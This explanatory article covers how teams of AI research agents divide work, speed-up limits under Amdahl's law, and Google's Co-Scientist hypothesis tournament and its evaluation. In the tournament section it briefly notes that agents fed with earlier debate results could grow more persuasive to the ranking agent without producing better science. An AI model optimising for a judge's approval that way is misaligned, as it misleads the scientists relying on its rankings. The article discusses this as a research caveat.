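# Teams of AI agents in scientific research: how they divide the work, how much time they save and where they fail

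## What a team of research agents is

A team of research agents is two or more AI programs that work on one scientific project and can pass work or messages to each other. Each agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools, such as web search, a programming environment or a database, to pursue a task set by a person or another agent. Researchers have used such teams to search literature, propose drugs, find equations and run studies with human participants.

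### Models, agents and context windows

A language model is a program that has learned to predict text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, which adjusts numbers called parameters and, as a side effect, stores factual knowledge in them. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes this built-in knowledge from the context, the text available to the model when it answers. Models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. On recent Claude models, an English word is about 1.8 tokens, according to the website AI Toolbox. Developers charge by the token, so tokens also serve as a measure of how much computing a job uses.

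A model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs tool calls, which are pieces of output in an agreed format that the surrounding software runs as instructions. The software then adds the result to the model's context. The review *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* gives the example of an agent that needs a compound's boiling point. The agent works out that it lacks the figure, calls a tool that searches a chemical database and uses the result to plan its next step. It repeats this cycle until it reaches its goal.

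The same loop lets an agent recover from its mistakes. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to a liquid-handling robot and asked it to carry out two well-known coupling reactions. The agent's first program used the wrong name for a heater-shaker command, so the agent searched the robot's documentation and corrected the program. The corrected program ran, and chemical analysis found the target product of both reactions.

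*Beyond AI as Assistants (2026)* represents an agent as $A = (L, C, \tau)$, where $L$ is the language model, $C$ the context it receives and $\tau$ the tools available to it. Two agents on a team can share the same $L$ and differ only in $C$ and $\tau$. Many "specialist" agents are the same model given different instructions, documents and tools.

The context has a maximum size, called the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* compares to a working memory. Instructions, tool descriptions, tool results and the model's own output all take up room in it. Anthropic's current models hold up to a million tokens. At 1.8 tokens a word, an 8,000-word paper takes about 14,000 tokens, so about seventy papers would fill the window and leave no room for analysis. The practical limit is lower, because accuracy and recall decline as the text grows, an effect Anthropic calls context rot.

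### The stages of a project

In a typical project, researchers read what others have found, form a hypothesis, plan an experiment and carry it out, then analyse the data, check the result and write it up. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into eight stages, from generating ideas to peer review and finally to making posters, slides and videos.

The stages don't always run in order, because an analysis can refute the hypothesis and a reviewer's objection can send the project back for another experiment. Errors can also carry over between stages, so that a misread paper leads to a hypothesis, then an experiment, then a published claim. Kong and colleagues consider this a particular danger with AI systems, which can produce plausible output at each stage without keeping the evidence behind it. An agent can carry out an experiment directly if it only involves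 running code, but it needs a robot or a person for work with cells and pipettes.

### Why use more than one agent

A single agent can work through all of these stages. One reason to add more is to save time by working in parallel, since ten agents reading five papers each finish far sooner than one agent reading fifty. Anthropic built a search feature on this principle in 2025, and the software developer Simon Willison quotes its finding that the team of agents did especially well on questions with many separate directions to pursue. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that unless the developer arranges for agents to run side by side, they may run one after another, so that the user pays for several agents and saves no time.

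The context window is another reason to use more than one agent. In a long session, every file and abandoned idea stays in the window and, according to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026), slows the responses and raises the cost. A second agent has its own window, so it can read half a million tokens and return a page to the first.

A single agent can get around the limit with a technique called compaction. When its window is nearly full, the software asks the model to summarise everything so far and continue from the summary. Anthropic notes that compaction may drop details. A page from a second agent may also drop details, but it is written to answer a particular question, and the first agent's own working material stays intact in the meantime.

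Developers also want separate viewpoints. An agent that has spent hours on an argument has all of its reasoning in context, including false starts, while a second agent can be given only the claim and the data. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence (2026)* distinguishes teams whose members have different functions from teams whose members debate, criticising and revising competing hypotheses. In both kinds of team, a critic needs specific things to check. Anthropic warns that a verifier, a program or agent that checks work before others rely on it, will approve almost anything if its only instruction is to see whether the work is good.

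### Dividing by stage and dividing by item

When a team divides its work by stage, each agent has a role. *Model Discovery Agent (2026)* describes Robin, a system for experimental biology from the research organisation FutureHouse, as having agents called Crow and Falcon that search the literature and another called Finch that analyses data. Developers can give each agent the tools and instructions that suit its role, and handovers are convenient points to check the work. But agents working on a single hypothesis mostly have to wait for one another, and Finch, for example, can't analyse the data until someone has done the experiment.

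When a team divides its work by item, every agent does the same job on a different gene, paper or lemma (a small result used to prove a larger one). If the items are independent, all the agents can start at once. If one lemma relies on another, either one agent has to wait or somebody has to tell the second agent what the first has assumed.

Many projects mix the two, with one agent forming the hypothesis and twenty reading papers about it. Anthropic recommends dividing the work by the material each agent needs rather than by the type of work. By that rule, an agent that has read everything about one gene should probably also analyse that gene's data, even though reading and analysis are different stages.

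### Three forms of organisation

*Puzzles to Paradigms* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on the study of human cooperation to list what a team needs to coordinate divided work. The team must assign the tasks, put them in order and combine the results. Its members need a shared understanding of the goal, the assumptions and the state of the work, and they need to see what the others are doing. The basic forms of organisation differ mainly in where this coordination happens.

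In a **fixed sequence**, the developer sets the order in advance, and each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. For example, a reading agent passes its notes to a hypothesis agent, which passes a hypothesis to a planning agent. The sequence can include a loop in which one agent drafts and a verifier returns the draft with objections, until the verifier accepts it or a set number of rounds is reached. A fixed sequence is easy to follow and repair, but it works poorly when agents find something unexpected, because the order can't change in response.

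In a team with a **lead agent and helpers**, the lead agent splits the task, assigns the parts to the helpers and combines what they return. In *DiscoveryAgent (2026)*, a director agent tests one hypothesis by sending work to agents that run code, search the web or carry out longer literature investigations. An outer loop keeps track of the hypotheses, and scientists can steer which ones the system pursues. Larger systems add layers. *Closing the Empirical Loop* describes a master agent above "orchestrators" that can create helpers of their own.

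Anthropic suggests that most developers start with this form because it handles the widest range of problems with the least coordination. Its weak point is the lead agent. If one helper finds something that matters to another, the lead agent has to recognise that it matters and pass it on. Details often get lost after several such handovers.

In a team of **peers with a shared record**, no agent directs the rest. The agents coordinate through a database, task graph, code repository or forum, where each can see what the others have done and what is left. In *AutoScientists (2026)*, the agents discuss research directions in shared forums and settle them collectively. A finding is available to every agent as soon as it is posted, and the work continues if one agent stops. But two agents may follow the same lead without noticing. Agents may also keep answering each other's posts indefinitely,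 using up tokens without settling anything, so Anthropic advises developers to build in a stopping rule, such as a time limit or a number of rounds without a new finding.

*A Society of Researchers (2026)* proposes communities of thousands of agents with grants, peer review and reputations. A human would issue calls for research rather than assign tasks.

Working systems often combine these forms. The team in *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations (2026)* has both a lead agent and a shared record. The lead agent is a principal investigator, which assigns the tasks and prepares the final answer, and the other two agents are "students". All three receive the same question, code for exact calculations and list of tests that the final answer must pass. Each runs its programs in a separate workspace, and after every round the agents add their formulas, failed examples and next tasks to the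 record, which all three can read.

### A small project, step by step

An invented example shows what the agents in such a team pass to one another. A plant biologist has grown two varieties of barley, one of them hardy, with and without water, and has measured the activity of 40 genes in 24 plants. She wants to know which genes to test in a greenhouse experiment. Her team has a lead agent and two helpers. All three can run code and use a shared folder, and one helper can also search the literature.

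The lead agent receives the question, the data file, the biologist's notes on the plants and an instruction to name at most three genes. It writes a plan in the folder and sends out two assignments:

- The reading helper receives the forty gene names. It is to look for published evidence that each gene affects drought survival in any cereal, and to return one line per gene with the paper that supports it.
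- The analysis helper receives the data file. For each gene it is to test whether drought raises activity more in the hardy variety than in the other, and to return a table of the differences with their uncertainties.

Neither helper needs the other's answer, so they work at the same time. The reading helper reads sixty papers, around 860,000 tokens, and returns forty lines, perhaps 3,000 tokens. The analysis helper returns a table in which nine genes stand out, and saves its code in the folder. Four genes look promising in both results.

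The check can start only after the analysis is finished. The lead agent restarts the reading helper with an empty context window and makes it the verifier. This time it receives the data file, the code and the biologist's notes, but not the list of favoured genes. It finds two plants that are marked as dry in the data file but recorded as watered in the notes. With the labels corrected, one of the four genes drops out. The lead agent writes a short report that names the other three and explains the correction, and the biologist decides what to grow.

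The team could still be wrong. Suppose several of the sixty papers linked one of the three genes to heat, but the reading helper left this out of its line on that gene because the lead agent had asked only about drought. If the dry plants also stood in the warmer room, the greenhouse experiment may test the wrong cause, and the lead agent would have no information in its context that revealed the mistake.

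With 4,000 genes instead of forty, the lead agent would also divide the reading by item, perhaps giving forty genes to each of a hundred helpers. The instructions could stay the same, but the lead agent would have to read 4,000 lines and reconcile a hundred helpers' ideas of what counts as evidence.

### From one agent to many

*Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) traces programs that search for scientific laws to systems of the 1970s and 1980s such as BACON, which looked for simple numerical laws. The first language-model agents to attract wide notice in the laboratory sciences worked alone. *ChemCrow* (2023) gave one model 18 tools for chemistry, and in December 2023 Boiko and colleagues published their robot chemist, Coscientist. Role-playing teams followed in 2024, including SciAgents, for materials, and the Virtual Lab, where an agent acting as principal investigator led specialists and a critic,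 according to the commentary *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*. *Robin* (Ghareeb and Chang, 2025) combined literature agents and data-analysis agents in one workflow. On 19 May 2026 *Nature* published both Robin and Google's Co-Scientist, which is unrelated to Boiko's Coscientist. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around a supervisor agent and a queue of tasks. Both Robin and Co-Scientist were designed to work with a scientist, and both ran on models that were more than a year old by then: Gemini 2.0 for Co-Scientist, and OpenAI's o4-mini with Claude 3.7 for Robin, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

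## How much time dividing the work can save

In the barley project, the lead agent has to write the plan before the helpers start reading and the report after they finish, so adding helpers doesn't shorten either step. The same limit applies to computer processors. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that the part of a job that has to run in sequence limits how much adding processors can speed it up.

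### Amdahl's law

Suppose one agent would take a time of 1 to do a whole job. Let $p$ be the share of the job that can run in parallel, so that $1-p$ is the share that must run in sequence. If $n$ agents divide the parallel share equally, they finish it in $p/n$, while the rest still takes $1-p$. The speed-up, meaning the time for one agent divided by the time for the team, is therefore

$$S(n) = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}.$$

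If 90% of the work can be divided among agents ($p = 0.9$), ten agents need 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original time, a speed-up of 5.3. A thousand agents give a speed-up of 9.9. The speed-up can't exceed 10, because adding agents doesn't shorten the tenth of the work that must be done sequentially.

The literature tool in *AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) spends 28 seconds working out what the user wants and writing search queries, then about 25 seconds scoring each paper. With five papers, the whole job takes 155 seconds if they are scored one after another and an estimated 53 seconds with five workers. That is a speed-up of 2.9, matching Amdahl's law for $p = 0.82$. The real speed-up is probably smaller, because the estimate assumes that every paper takes the average time to score. Single calls to the model took between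 13 and 58 seconds, and a batch has to wait for its slowest call. If one of the five calls took 49 seconds, as about one in twenty did, the job would take 77 seconds.

With more papers, the estimated speed-up from the same five workers rises to 4.3 because the opening 28 seconds become a smaller part of the job. The computer scientist John Gustafson argued in 1988 that people with a more powerful machine tend to take on a bigger problem, and that the share of the work that can be done in parallel often grows with the problem. If ten agents spend 90% of their elapsed time working in parallel, one agent would need 0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1 times as long to do the same job.

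Researchers may well prefer to use extra agents to do a bigger job rather than to finish the same job sooner. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps*, had agents look for ways to widen the energy gap that protects certain quantum states of electrons. In the first two hours, a team of 18 agents tried 38 distinct search strategies, while two agents working alone tried 6 between them. The team had nine times as many agents but tried only about six times as many strategies. The comparison doesn't measure speed-up in Amdahl's sense, because the team and the lone agents did different amounts of work.

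### The cost of coordination

Amdahl's law leaves out the time agents spend on one another. The simplest correction adds a cost $c$ for every agent on the team, such as the time a lead agent needs to read one helper's results:

$$T(n) = (1-p) + \frac{p}{n} + cn.$$

As the team grows, $p/n$ falls and $cn$ rises. The total time is lowest when one more agent would save as much time as it adds, so $p/n^2 = c$, or $n = \sqrt{p/c}$. With $p = 0.9$ and $c = 0.001$, the fastest team has 30 agents. It takes 0.1 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.16 of the original time, a speed-up of 6.25. With 100 agents the speed-up is only 4.8, and 1,000 agents are slower than one.

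The time spent on coordination grows even faster with team size if every agent has to keep up with every other. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) point out in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* that a team of $n$ agents has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so ten agents make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. If each pair adds 0.001 of the time one agent would need to do all the work, a team of ten finishes fastest.

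| Agents | Speed-up with no coordination cost | Cost of 0.001 per agent | Cost of 0.001 per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 6.25 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.9 | 0.002 |

These overhead figures are illustrative, but because of the square root, a developer has to cut the overhead per agent to a quarter to double the best team size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) derives a similar square root for teams of people who use AI. In its worked example, the best team size falls from 100 people to 18 as the AI improves, because each person produces more work that the others must integrate.

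*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) corrects Amdahl's law differently, by multiplying the number of agents by an efficiency below 1. At an efficiency of 0.5, ten agents work like five, and the speed-up for $p = 0.9$ drops from 5.3 to 3.6. If the efficiency stays constant, though, each added agent still increases the speed-up a little. Adding agents slows the team down only if coordination takes a growing share of each agent's time.

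Some teams are slower than one agent. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, compared a single Claude Code agent with six existing multi-agent systems on nine jobs, including programs, textbooks and a climate analysis. Five of the six produced fewer finished words per second than the single agent. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the time helpers spend rediscovering information the lead agent already has, and the time spent reconciling outputs that don't fit together. Their own system starts each helper with a copy of the lead agent's context and has the lead agent write down shared conventions first. It then runs a group of subtasks in parallel only if the time for the slowest subtask, plus the time needed to agree on conventions, is well below the combined time for all the subtasks.

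This system was on average 2.6 times faster than the single agent, with similar quality scores. On a mathematics reference book, it wrote six chapters in parallel, but four appendices full of cross-references were faster to write one after another. The choice between parallel and sequential work depends on forecasts, and models predict how many tokens a subtask will produce much better than how long it will take. The rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.77 for tokens and only 0.16 for time. Lin and colleagues therefore plan in tokens, which works for writing but leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for a database or a long calculation.

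### The critical path

Amdahl's law divides a job into one sequential block and one that can be split evenly. A real project has many steps, and some can start before others have finished. Its elapsed time depends on the **critical path**, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another.

Suppose the barley project needs 5 minutes for the plan, 60 for the reading, 20 for the analysis, 15 for the check and 5 for the report. One agent working alone needs 105 minutes. The team with two helpers needs 85, because the reading helper also does the check and can't start it until the reading is finished. A separate verifier could check the analysis while the reading continues, cutting the total to 70. With three readers instead of one, the reading takes 20 minutes and the project takes 45. The plan, the analysis, the check and the report now form the critical path, so a fourth reader would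 save no more time. The greenhouse experiment would still add weeks to the project, however the agents divide the work.

All four arrangements involve the same 105 minutes of agents' work. Every call to a model adds to the cost, but only calls on the critical path delay the answer, so the software described in *LAMaS* (2026) concentrates on shortening those. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that leading agent systems take 10 to 60 minutes per task in realistic settings.

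The number of agents working at once is a poor guide to the time saved. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as lead agents, found that running the most helpers at once doesn't give the largest saving. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) warns that some developers of research agents calculate speed-up by dividing the team's total work by its critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. Redundant helpers inflate that ratio. Ten helpers that all ran the same search would give a ratio of nearly ten without saving any time. A fair measure of speed-up compares the team's time with that of a separate run without the team.

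### Time saved and tokens spent

Dividing the work can reduce elapsed time while increasing the total number of tokens. Each agent reads instructions and background that a single agent would read only once, and every message takes tokens to write and more tokens to read. Suppose ten agents share a job of which 90% can be divided ($p = 0.9$), and each needs extra reading equal to 5% of the job. Because they read at the same time, the elapsed time rises by 0.05, to 0.24 of what a single agent would take, and the speed-up is still 4.2. But the total work rises by ten times 0.05, so the user pays 50% more.

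Wu and colleagues measured token use as teams of 1 to 32 agents built eight web applications. Total tokens kept rising with team size. Tokens per agent fell until teams reached about eight agents and then rose, so beyond that size token use grew faster than the team. Eight isn't necessarily the best size, because the user pays for the total and tokens per agent don't measure time or quality. Wu and colleagues compare this result with *The Mythical Man-Month*, in which the software engineer Frederick Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. When they sent most communication through one coordinator, token use was comparable to that of rival systems, but the work took longer.

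### A test with one to five agents

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) tests whether real teams of agents obey Amdahl's law. It treats a team as a distributed system, a group of computers that solve a problem by exchanging messages. In both cases the members work at the same time, each sees only part of the project, and any of them can fail.

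Distributed systems theory leads to two predictions about teams of agents. First, a team should save more time when more of its task can run in parallel, up to the limit set by Amdahl's law. Second, the way a team assigns tasks should determine how it loses time. Central assignment should keep conflicts and messages down but leave the team waiting for its slowest member. Agents that choose their own tasks should be able to cover for a slow colleague, but they should also send more messages and conflict more often.

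The agents wrote code for three projects: a mathematics library, an analysis of simulated sales data and a program for drawing graphics. Each project consisted of 20 small functions with tests, and the researchers varied how many functions depended on one another. In the highly parallel version, 18 of the 20 were independent. Ten formed a chain in the mixed version and 16 in the highly serial version. The researchers set $p$ at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 for these versions, which gives five agents a maximum speed-up of 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2. Every team used copies of one model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2, and the researchers ran each combination five times.

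In the first experiment, a program assigned all the functions before work started. As predicted, speed-ups were largest for parallel tasks, smaller for mixed ones and smallest for serial ones, which barely sped up at all. On the highly parallel tasks, the typical speed-up was 2.19, significantly below Amdahl's limit. The GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams accounted for most of the shortfall. When the Claude teams were considered separately, their speed-up was not significantly below the limit.

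The law therefore worked better as an upper limit on the speedup than as a prediction of it. Mieczkowski and colleagues state more firmly in the published abstract than in the preprint that team scaling follows the classical laws. They also estimated $p$ roughly by counting functions, which measures the parallel share of the time only if all functions take about equally long. The agents themselves reported when a function was complete, so the times show how long they took to finish the work, whether or not it was correct.

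On serial tasks, where extra agents had little to do, teams with assigned work used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent for an average speed-up of 1.13 times. Idle agents kept sending messages. In one run with Gemini, 45% of the replies achieved nothing, and many of these offered help or congratulations to the agent that was still working.

### Assigned and self-chosen tasks

In the second experiment the agents chose their own functions, and the median speed-up fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so at least half of these runs took longer than a single agent did. The agents overwrote one another's files and started work on functions whose dependencies weren't ready. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Larger teams sent more messages and used more tokens without finishing sooner.

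Self-organising teams did wait less for slow members, as the theory predicted. The slowest agent in a round finished a median of 2.64 seconds after the average one when tasks were assigned, and 1.42 seconds after when agents chose their own. This saving was too small to make up for the conflicts. The comparison may even favour the self-organising teams, because the researchers repeated runs that hit the limit on rounds. They had to do this 91 times, all for self-organising teams.

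The experiment doesn't show whether a team should have a lead agent, because the centralised teams had a program with every dependency already specified. A lead agent has to work out the dependencies itself, and it can hold up the others. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026) timed a Claude Code team on one long programming task. The lead agent spent 73% of its time waiting for its helpers.

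Mao and colleagues replaced the lead agent with a queue, from which only one agent can claim each task, and a shared log of findings and failed attempts. On ten long tasks, two agents running Claude Opus 5.5 took an average of 65 minutes, compared with 131 for one agent, and cost slightly less. Four agents were 2.49 times as fast as one. With GPT-6 Astra, two agents were 1.54 times as fast as one but cost about 50% more.

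These results seem to be the opposite of those in Mieczkowski and colleagues' second experiment, but the models were newer, the tasks took far longer than writing a short function, and agents could carry on without waiting for a round to end. Better rules for sharing work probably account for much of the gain, because when Mao and colleagues removed any single coordination mechanism, two agents were only about as fast as one. Peers without a leader can evidently save time, provided they have a reliable way to claim tasks and see what the others have found.

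### How agents differ from processors

Unlike a processor, which carries out an instruction exactly, an agent has to interpret it. In one of Mieczkowski and colleagues' runs, three copies of Gemini all claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is limited because agents communicate in ambiguous natural language and their failures are often errors of meaning. A system can usually detect a processor crash and restart the job, but a misunderstanding is harder to detect because the agent finishes its work as usual.

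Agents also vary in quality, and dividing the work gives a team more chances to include a bad result. If each helper has a 5% chance of misunderstanding its part, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten helpers understand their parts is only 60%. If a verifier catches one bad part and a helper has to repeat it, the elapsed time in the job with $p = 0.9$ rises from 0.19 to 0.28, even with an instant check, and the speed-up falls from 5.3 to 3.6.

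Variation can also help a team. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, so under it two agents can at best halve the time. Mao and colleagues' pair of Claude agents slightly beat that limit, at 2.02 times the speed of one agent. The margin is too small to be strong evidence, but the pair also cost less, which suggests that it did less work in total. Sharing results can reduce the work because an agent that reads about a colleague's failed attempt doesn't have to repeat it.

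Finally, Mieczkowski and colleagues fixed every dependency in advance, but researchers often discover them as they work. In the barley project, nobody knew that the analysis depended on two wrong labels until the verifier compared the data with the biologist's notes. If the helper then had to repeat the 20-minute analysis and the verifier had to repeat the 15-minute check, the project would take at least 80 minutes instead of 45, however many agents were free to help.

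## Generating and ranking hypotheses

A team of agents can easily produce hypotheses in parallel, but choosing among them is harder because a laboratory can test only a few. Google's Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses in a tournament, where an agent compares them two at a time and each one gets a rating based on its results.

Gottweis and colleagues first described the system in a preprint in February 2025. The *Nature* paper of May 2026 describes the same agents and tournament, and adds laboratory tests of drug combinations and experiments that change one part of the system at a time. The same month, Google announced a version for individual researchers called Hypothesis Generation, according to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026).

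### From a research goal to a ranked list

Gottweis and colleagues illustrate Co-Scientist with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. A scientist asks for a new hypothesis about how chemical changes to the nuclear pore complex, the gateway into a cell's nucleus, might cause the disease. The request can be one sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached. Co-Scientist turns it into a plan that lists the scientist's preferences, the constraints and the criteria for judging hypotheses. By default, a hypothesis must fit the goal and be plausible, new, testable and safe.

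The supervisor agent receives the plan, creates a queue of tasks and assigns them to six kinds of agent. In the published work, all of them ran on Gemini 2.0.

The generation agent searches the web for relevant papers, summarises them and bases hypotheses on them. It can also simulate a debate between experts to produce a refined hypothesis, or look for smaller assumptions that a laboratory could test and combine them into a larger claim. It passes on each hypothesis with a short summary and a category.

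The reflection agent reviews these hypotheses as a peer reviewer would. It begins with a quick review, without any search, to discard ideas that are plainly flawed or already known. It then searches the literature and gives the remaining hypotheses a full review. In a deeper review, it breaks the hypothesis into assumptions and checks each one separately, without the context of the others. If an assumption is wrong, the agent decides whether the whole hypothesis depends on it or whether a later revision could fix the problem. It may also step through a proposed experiment to see where it could fail. According to Google DeepMind, the system uses most of its computing to check hypotheses.

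The proximity agent maps how similar the hypotheses are. The system uses this map to remove duplicates and show the scientist a varied selection, which is useful because agents that share a model tend to converge on similar ideas.

The ranking agent uses the reviews and the map to run the tournament, then passes on the ratings and the reasons for each result. The evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on the top-ranked ones. It may combine the best features of several hypotheses, simplify one to make it easier to test, fill gaps with further reading or move away from the current favourites. It never overwrites the originals, and each new version must also enter the tournament, so a bad revision can't replace a good hypothesis without beating it.

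Finally, the meta-review agent reads the reviews and debates and looks for recurring problems. The software adds this agent's feedback to the other agents' instructions for the next round. For example, if 90% of the reviews of one ALS drug mentioned that it may not cross from the blood into the brain, the feedback would include an instruction for the reflection agent to check this every time. The model's parameters stay the same, so everything the system learns during a run is in the agents' context. At the end, the meta-review agent compiles the top hypotheses into an overview with suggested experiments, and can also suggest experts to consult.

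Throughout the run, Co-Scientist's lead agent, the supervisor, counts the hypotheses, pending reviews and matches played, and compares how well new and revised ideas do. It uses these figures to decide which agents to run next and when to stop. It also saves them in a shared memory so that the system can restart after a failure.

The scientist can change the goal during the run, review hypotheses or enter her own into the tournament. In the leukaemia study described below, writing the instructions took an expert clinician less than an hour, and the final review and selection took roughly three hours.

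### The tournament

Matching every pair of hypotheses would take too much computing, so the ranking agent tends to match similar ones and gives priority to those that are new or highly rated. It picks a winner between top-ranked hypotheses through a debate of several turns about their novelty, correctness and testability, and between lower-ranked ones through a single comparison.

The ratings use a method that the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess. Every hypothesis starts at 1200. If hypothesis $A$ has a rating of $R_A$ and its opponent $B$ has a rating of $R_B$, the expected score of $A$ is

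$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

With no draws, the expected score is the probability of winning. Two hypotheses with equal ratings each have a 50% chance. If $A$ has a rating of 1200 and $B$ has 1300, the exponent is 100/400 = 0.25. Since $10^{0.25}$ is about 1.78, $A$ has a 1/(1 + 1.78) = 36% chance of winning.

After the match, the rating of $A$ changes to

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A),$$

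where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets how far one match can move a rating. Suppose $K$ is 32, a common value in chess. If $A$ wins, it gains 32 × 0.64 = 20.5 points and $B$ loses the same number, which leaves them at 1220.5 and 1279.5. In a rematch, $A$ would have a 42% chance. If $A$ loses the first match, as expected, only 11.5 points change hands and the ratings become 1188.5 and 1311.5.

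An upset therefore moves the ratings more than an expected result does. If $A$ actually beats $B$ 36% of the time, its gains and losses cancel out over many matches and the ratings stay roughly the same.

Each match transfers points from the losing hypothesis to the winner, so the average rating stays at 1200 however good or bad the hypotheses are. Even if all of them were false, one would still win the tournament. The ranking agent is expected to prefer a hypothesis rated 1400 to an average one about 76% of the time.

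Elo ratings also place every hypothesis on one scale, which doesn't always suit scientific ideas. One hypothesis might beat a second because it is more original, the second might beat a third because it is more plausible, and the third might beat the first because it is easier to test. No set of ratings can predict all three results. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limitations but consider it a good guide to relative quality.

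Many matches can run at the same time, so the tournament suits a team of agents well. The revisions are harder to run in parallel because the evolution agent needs some match results to choose which hypotheses to improve.

### Whether higher ratings mean better hypotheses

The February 2025 preprint includes a test on GPQA diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Answers with higher Elo ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions. The ratings therefore carry some information about correctness, at least for questions whose answers experts already know. They may be less reliable for a new hypothesis, which can look weak to the model because it contradicts what the model has read.

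Gottweis and colleagues used 203 open research goals, mostly in biomedicine, to measure how the ratings of hypotheses changed with more computing. They divided each run into ten equal parts. Both the highest rating and the average of the top ten were higher in later parts, and the researchers saw no sign of levelling off.

However, the same Gemini models write the hypotheses, review them and judge the matches. The agents also receive feedback on what won earlier debates, so later hypotheses could become more persuasive to the ranking agent without becoming better science. This feedback indirectly optimises the Elo rating, although Gottweis and colleagues say the system doesn't do so directly. Rising ratings alone therefore don't show that the science has improved.

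A comparison with other systems has the same weakness. Seven biomedical researchers wrote 15 difficult goals and gave their own best guess for each. Co-Scientist's hypotheses then competed against these guesses and the output of five single models, again for Elo ratings. Co-Scientist got the highest ratings once it had used enough computing. But OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1 were competitive with much less computing and time, so the comparison doesn't show that dividing the work among agents caused the lead. Co-Scientist could also improve the researchers' guesses, and the improved guesses eventually had higher ratings than its own hypotheses.

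Rankings by outside judges are better evidence. Four models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three single models, and all four judges put Co-Scientist first. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one model's preferences, although the judges may share some preferences.

The researchers who had set the goals also judged the output for 11 of those goals, without knowing which system had produced it. They gave Co-Scientist an average of 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact, the highest scores of the four systems. They ranked the systems from 1 (best) to 4, and Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36.

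The lead in the ranking is very small. If there were no ties, the four systems' average ranks must average 2.5, so the other three systems averaged about 2.55, compared with 2.36 for the leader. A system ranked at random on 11 goals would average 2.36 or better about 40% of the time. Gottweis and colleagues say larger studies are needed for reliable conclusions.

### Changing one part at a time

Experiments in the *Nature* paper test what individual parts of Co-Scientist contribute. Several use AUC, the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

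| Part tested | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the reflection agent | Novelty score out of 10 for ideas already in print | 6.14 | 2.38 |
| Search for the reflection agent | AUC on GPQA | 0.643 | 0.651 |
| Revision by the evolution agent | Precision on GPQA | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| Revision by the evolution agent | Automatic quality score for hypotheses | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Feedback from the meta-review agent | AUC on a dataset built for the test | 0.521 | 0.597 |
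| Feedback from the meta-review agent | AUC on GPQA diamond | 0.629 | 0.634 |

The clearest improvement comes from search. Without it, the reflection agent mistook published ideas for fairly new ones. Even with search, Co-Scientist can miss earlier work behind a paywall because it relies on open-access papers. It also has little access to failed experiments, which often go unpublished.

Revision by the evolution agent made a moderate difference. The meta-review agent's feedback helped on the purpose-built dataset but hardly at all on GPQA diamond. Gottweis and colleagues also found that asking the ranking agent to stage a debate, instead of simply comparing hypotheses, made it better at ranking strong ones and less likely to favour one because of the order in which it read them.

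The reflection agent's AUC of 0.65 means that it scored a wrong answer above a right one about a third of the time. That is a high error rate for a reviewer whose judgements feed into the rest of the system. The test used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small and now old model, and current models would probably do better.

These experiments show that search, criticism and revision are useful, but one agent could do all three in turn. None of the experiments compares a team with a single agent given the same model, tools and computing budget, so they don't isolate the benefit of using several agents. The budgets would need to match because extra revision uses more computing.

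### Drugs for leukaemia

Ratings can't show whether a hypothesis is true, so Gottweis and colleagues also tested some of the hypotheses in the laboratory. These tests evaluated Co-Scientist as a whole, working with scientists who set the goals and chose which suggestions to test.

In one test, Gottweis and colleagues used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. They gave it 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, which makes 78,200 possible pairs. Cancer specialists picked five drugs from the 30 top-ranked suggestions for testing on leukaemia cells. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin inhibited the cells, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate had little or no effect.

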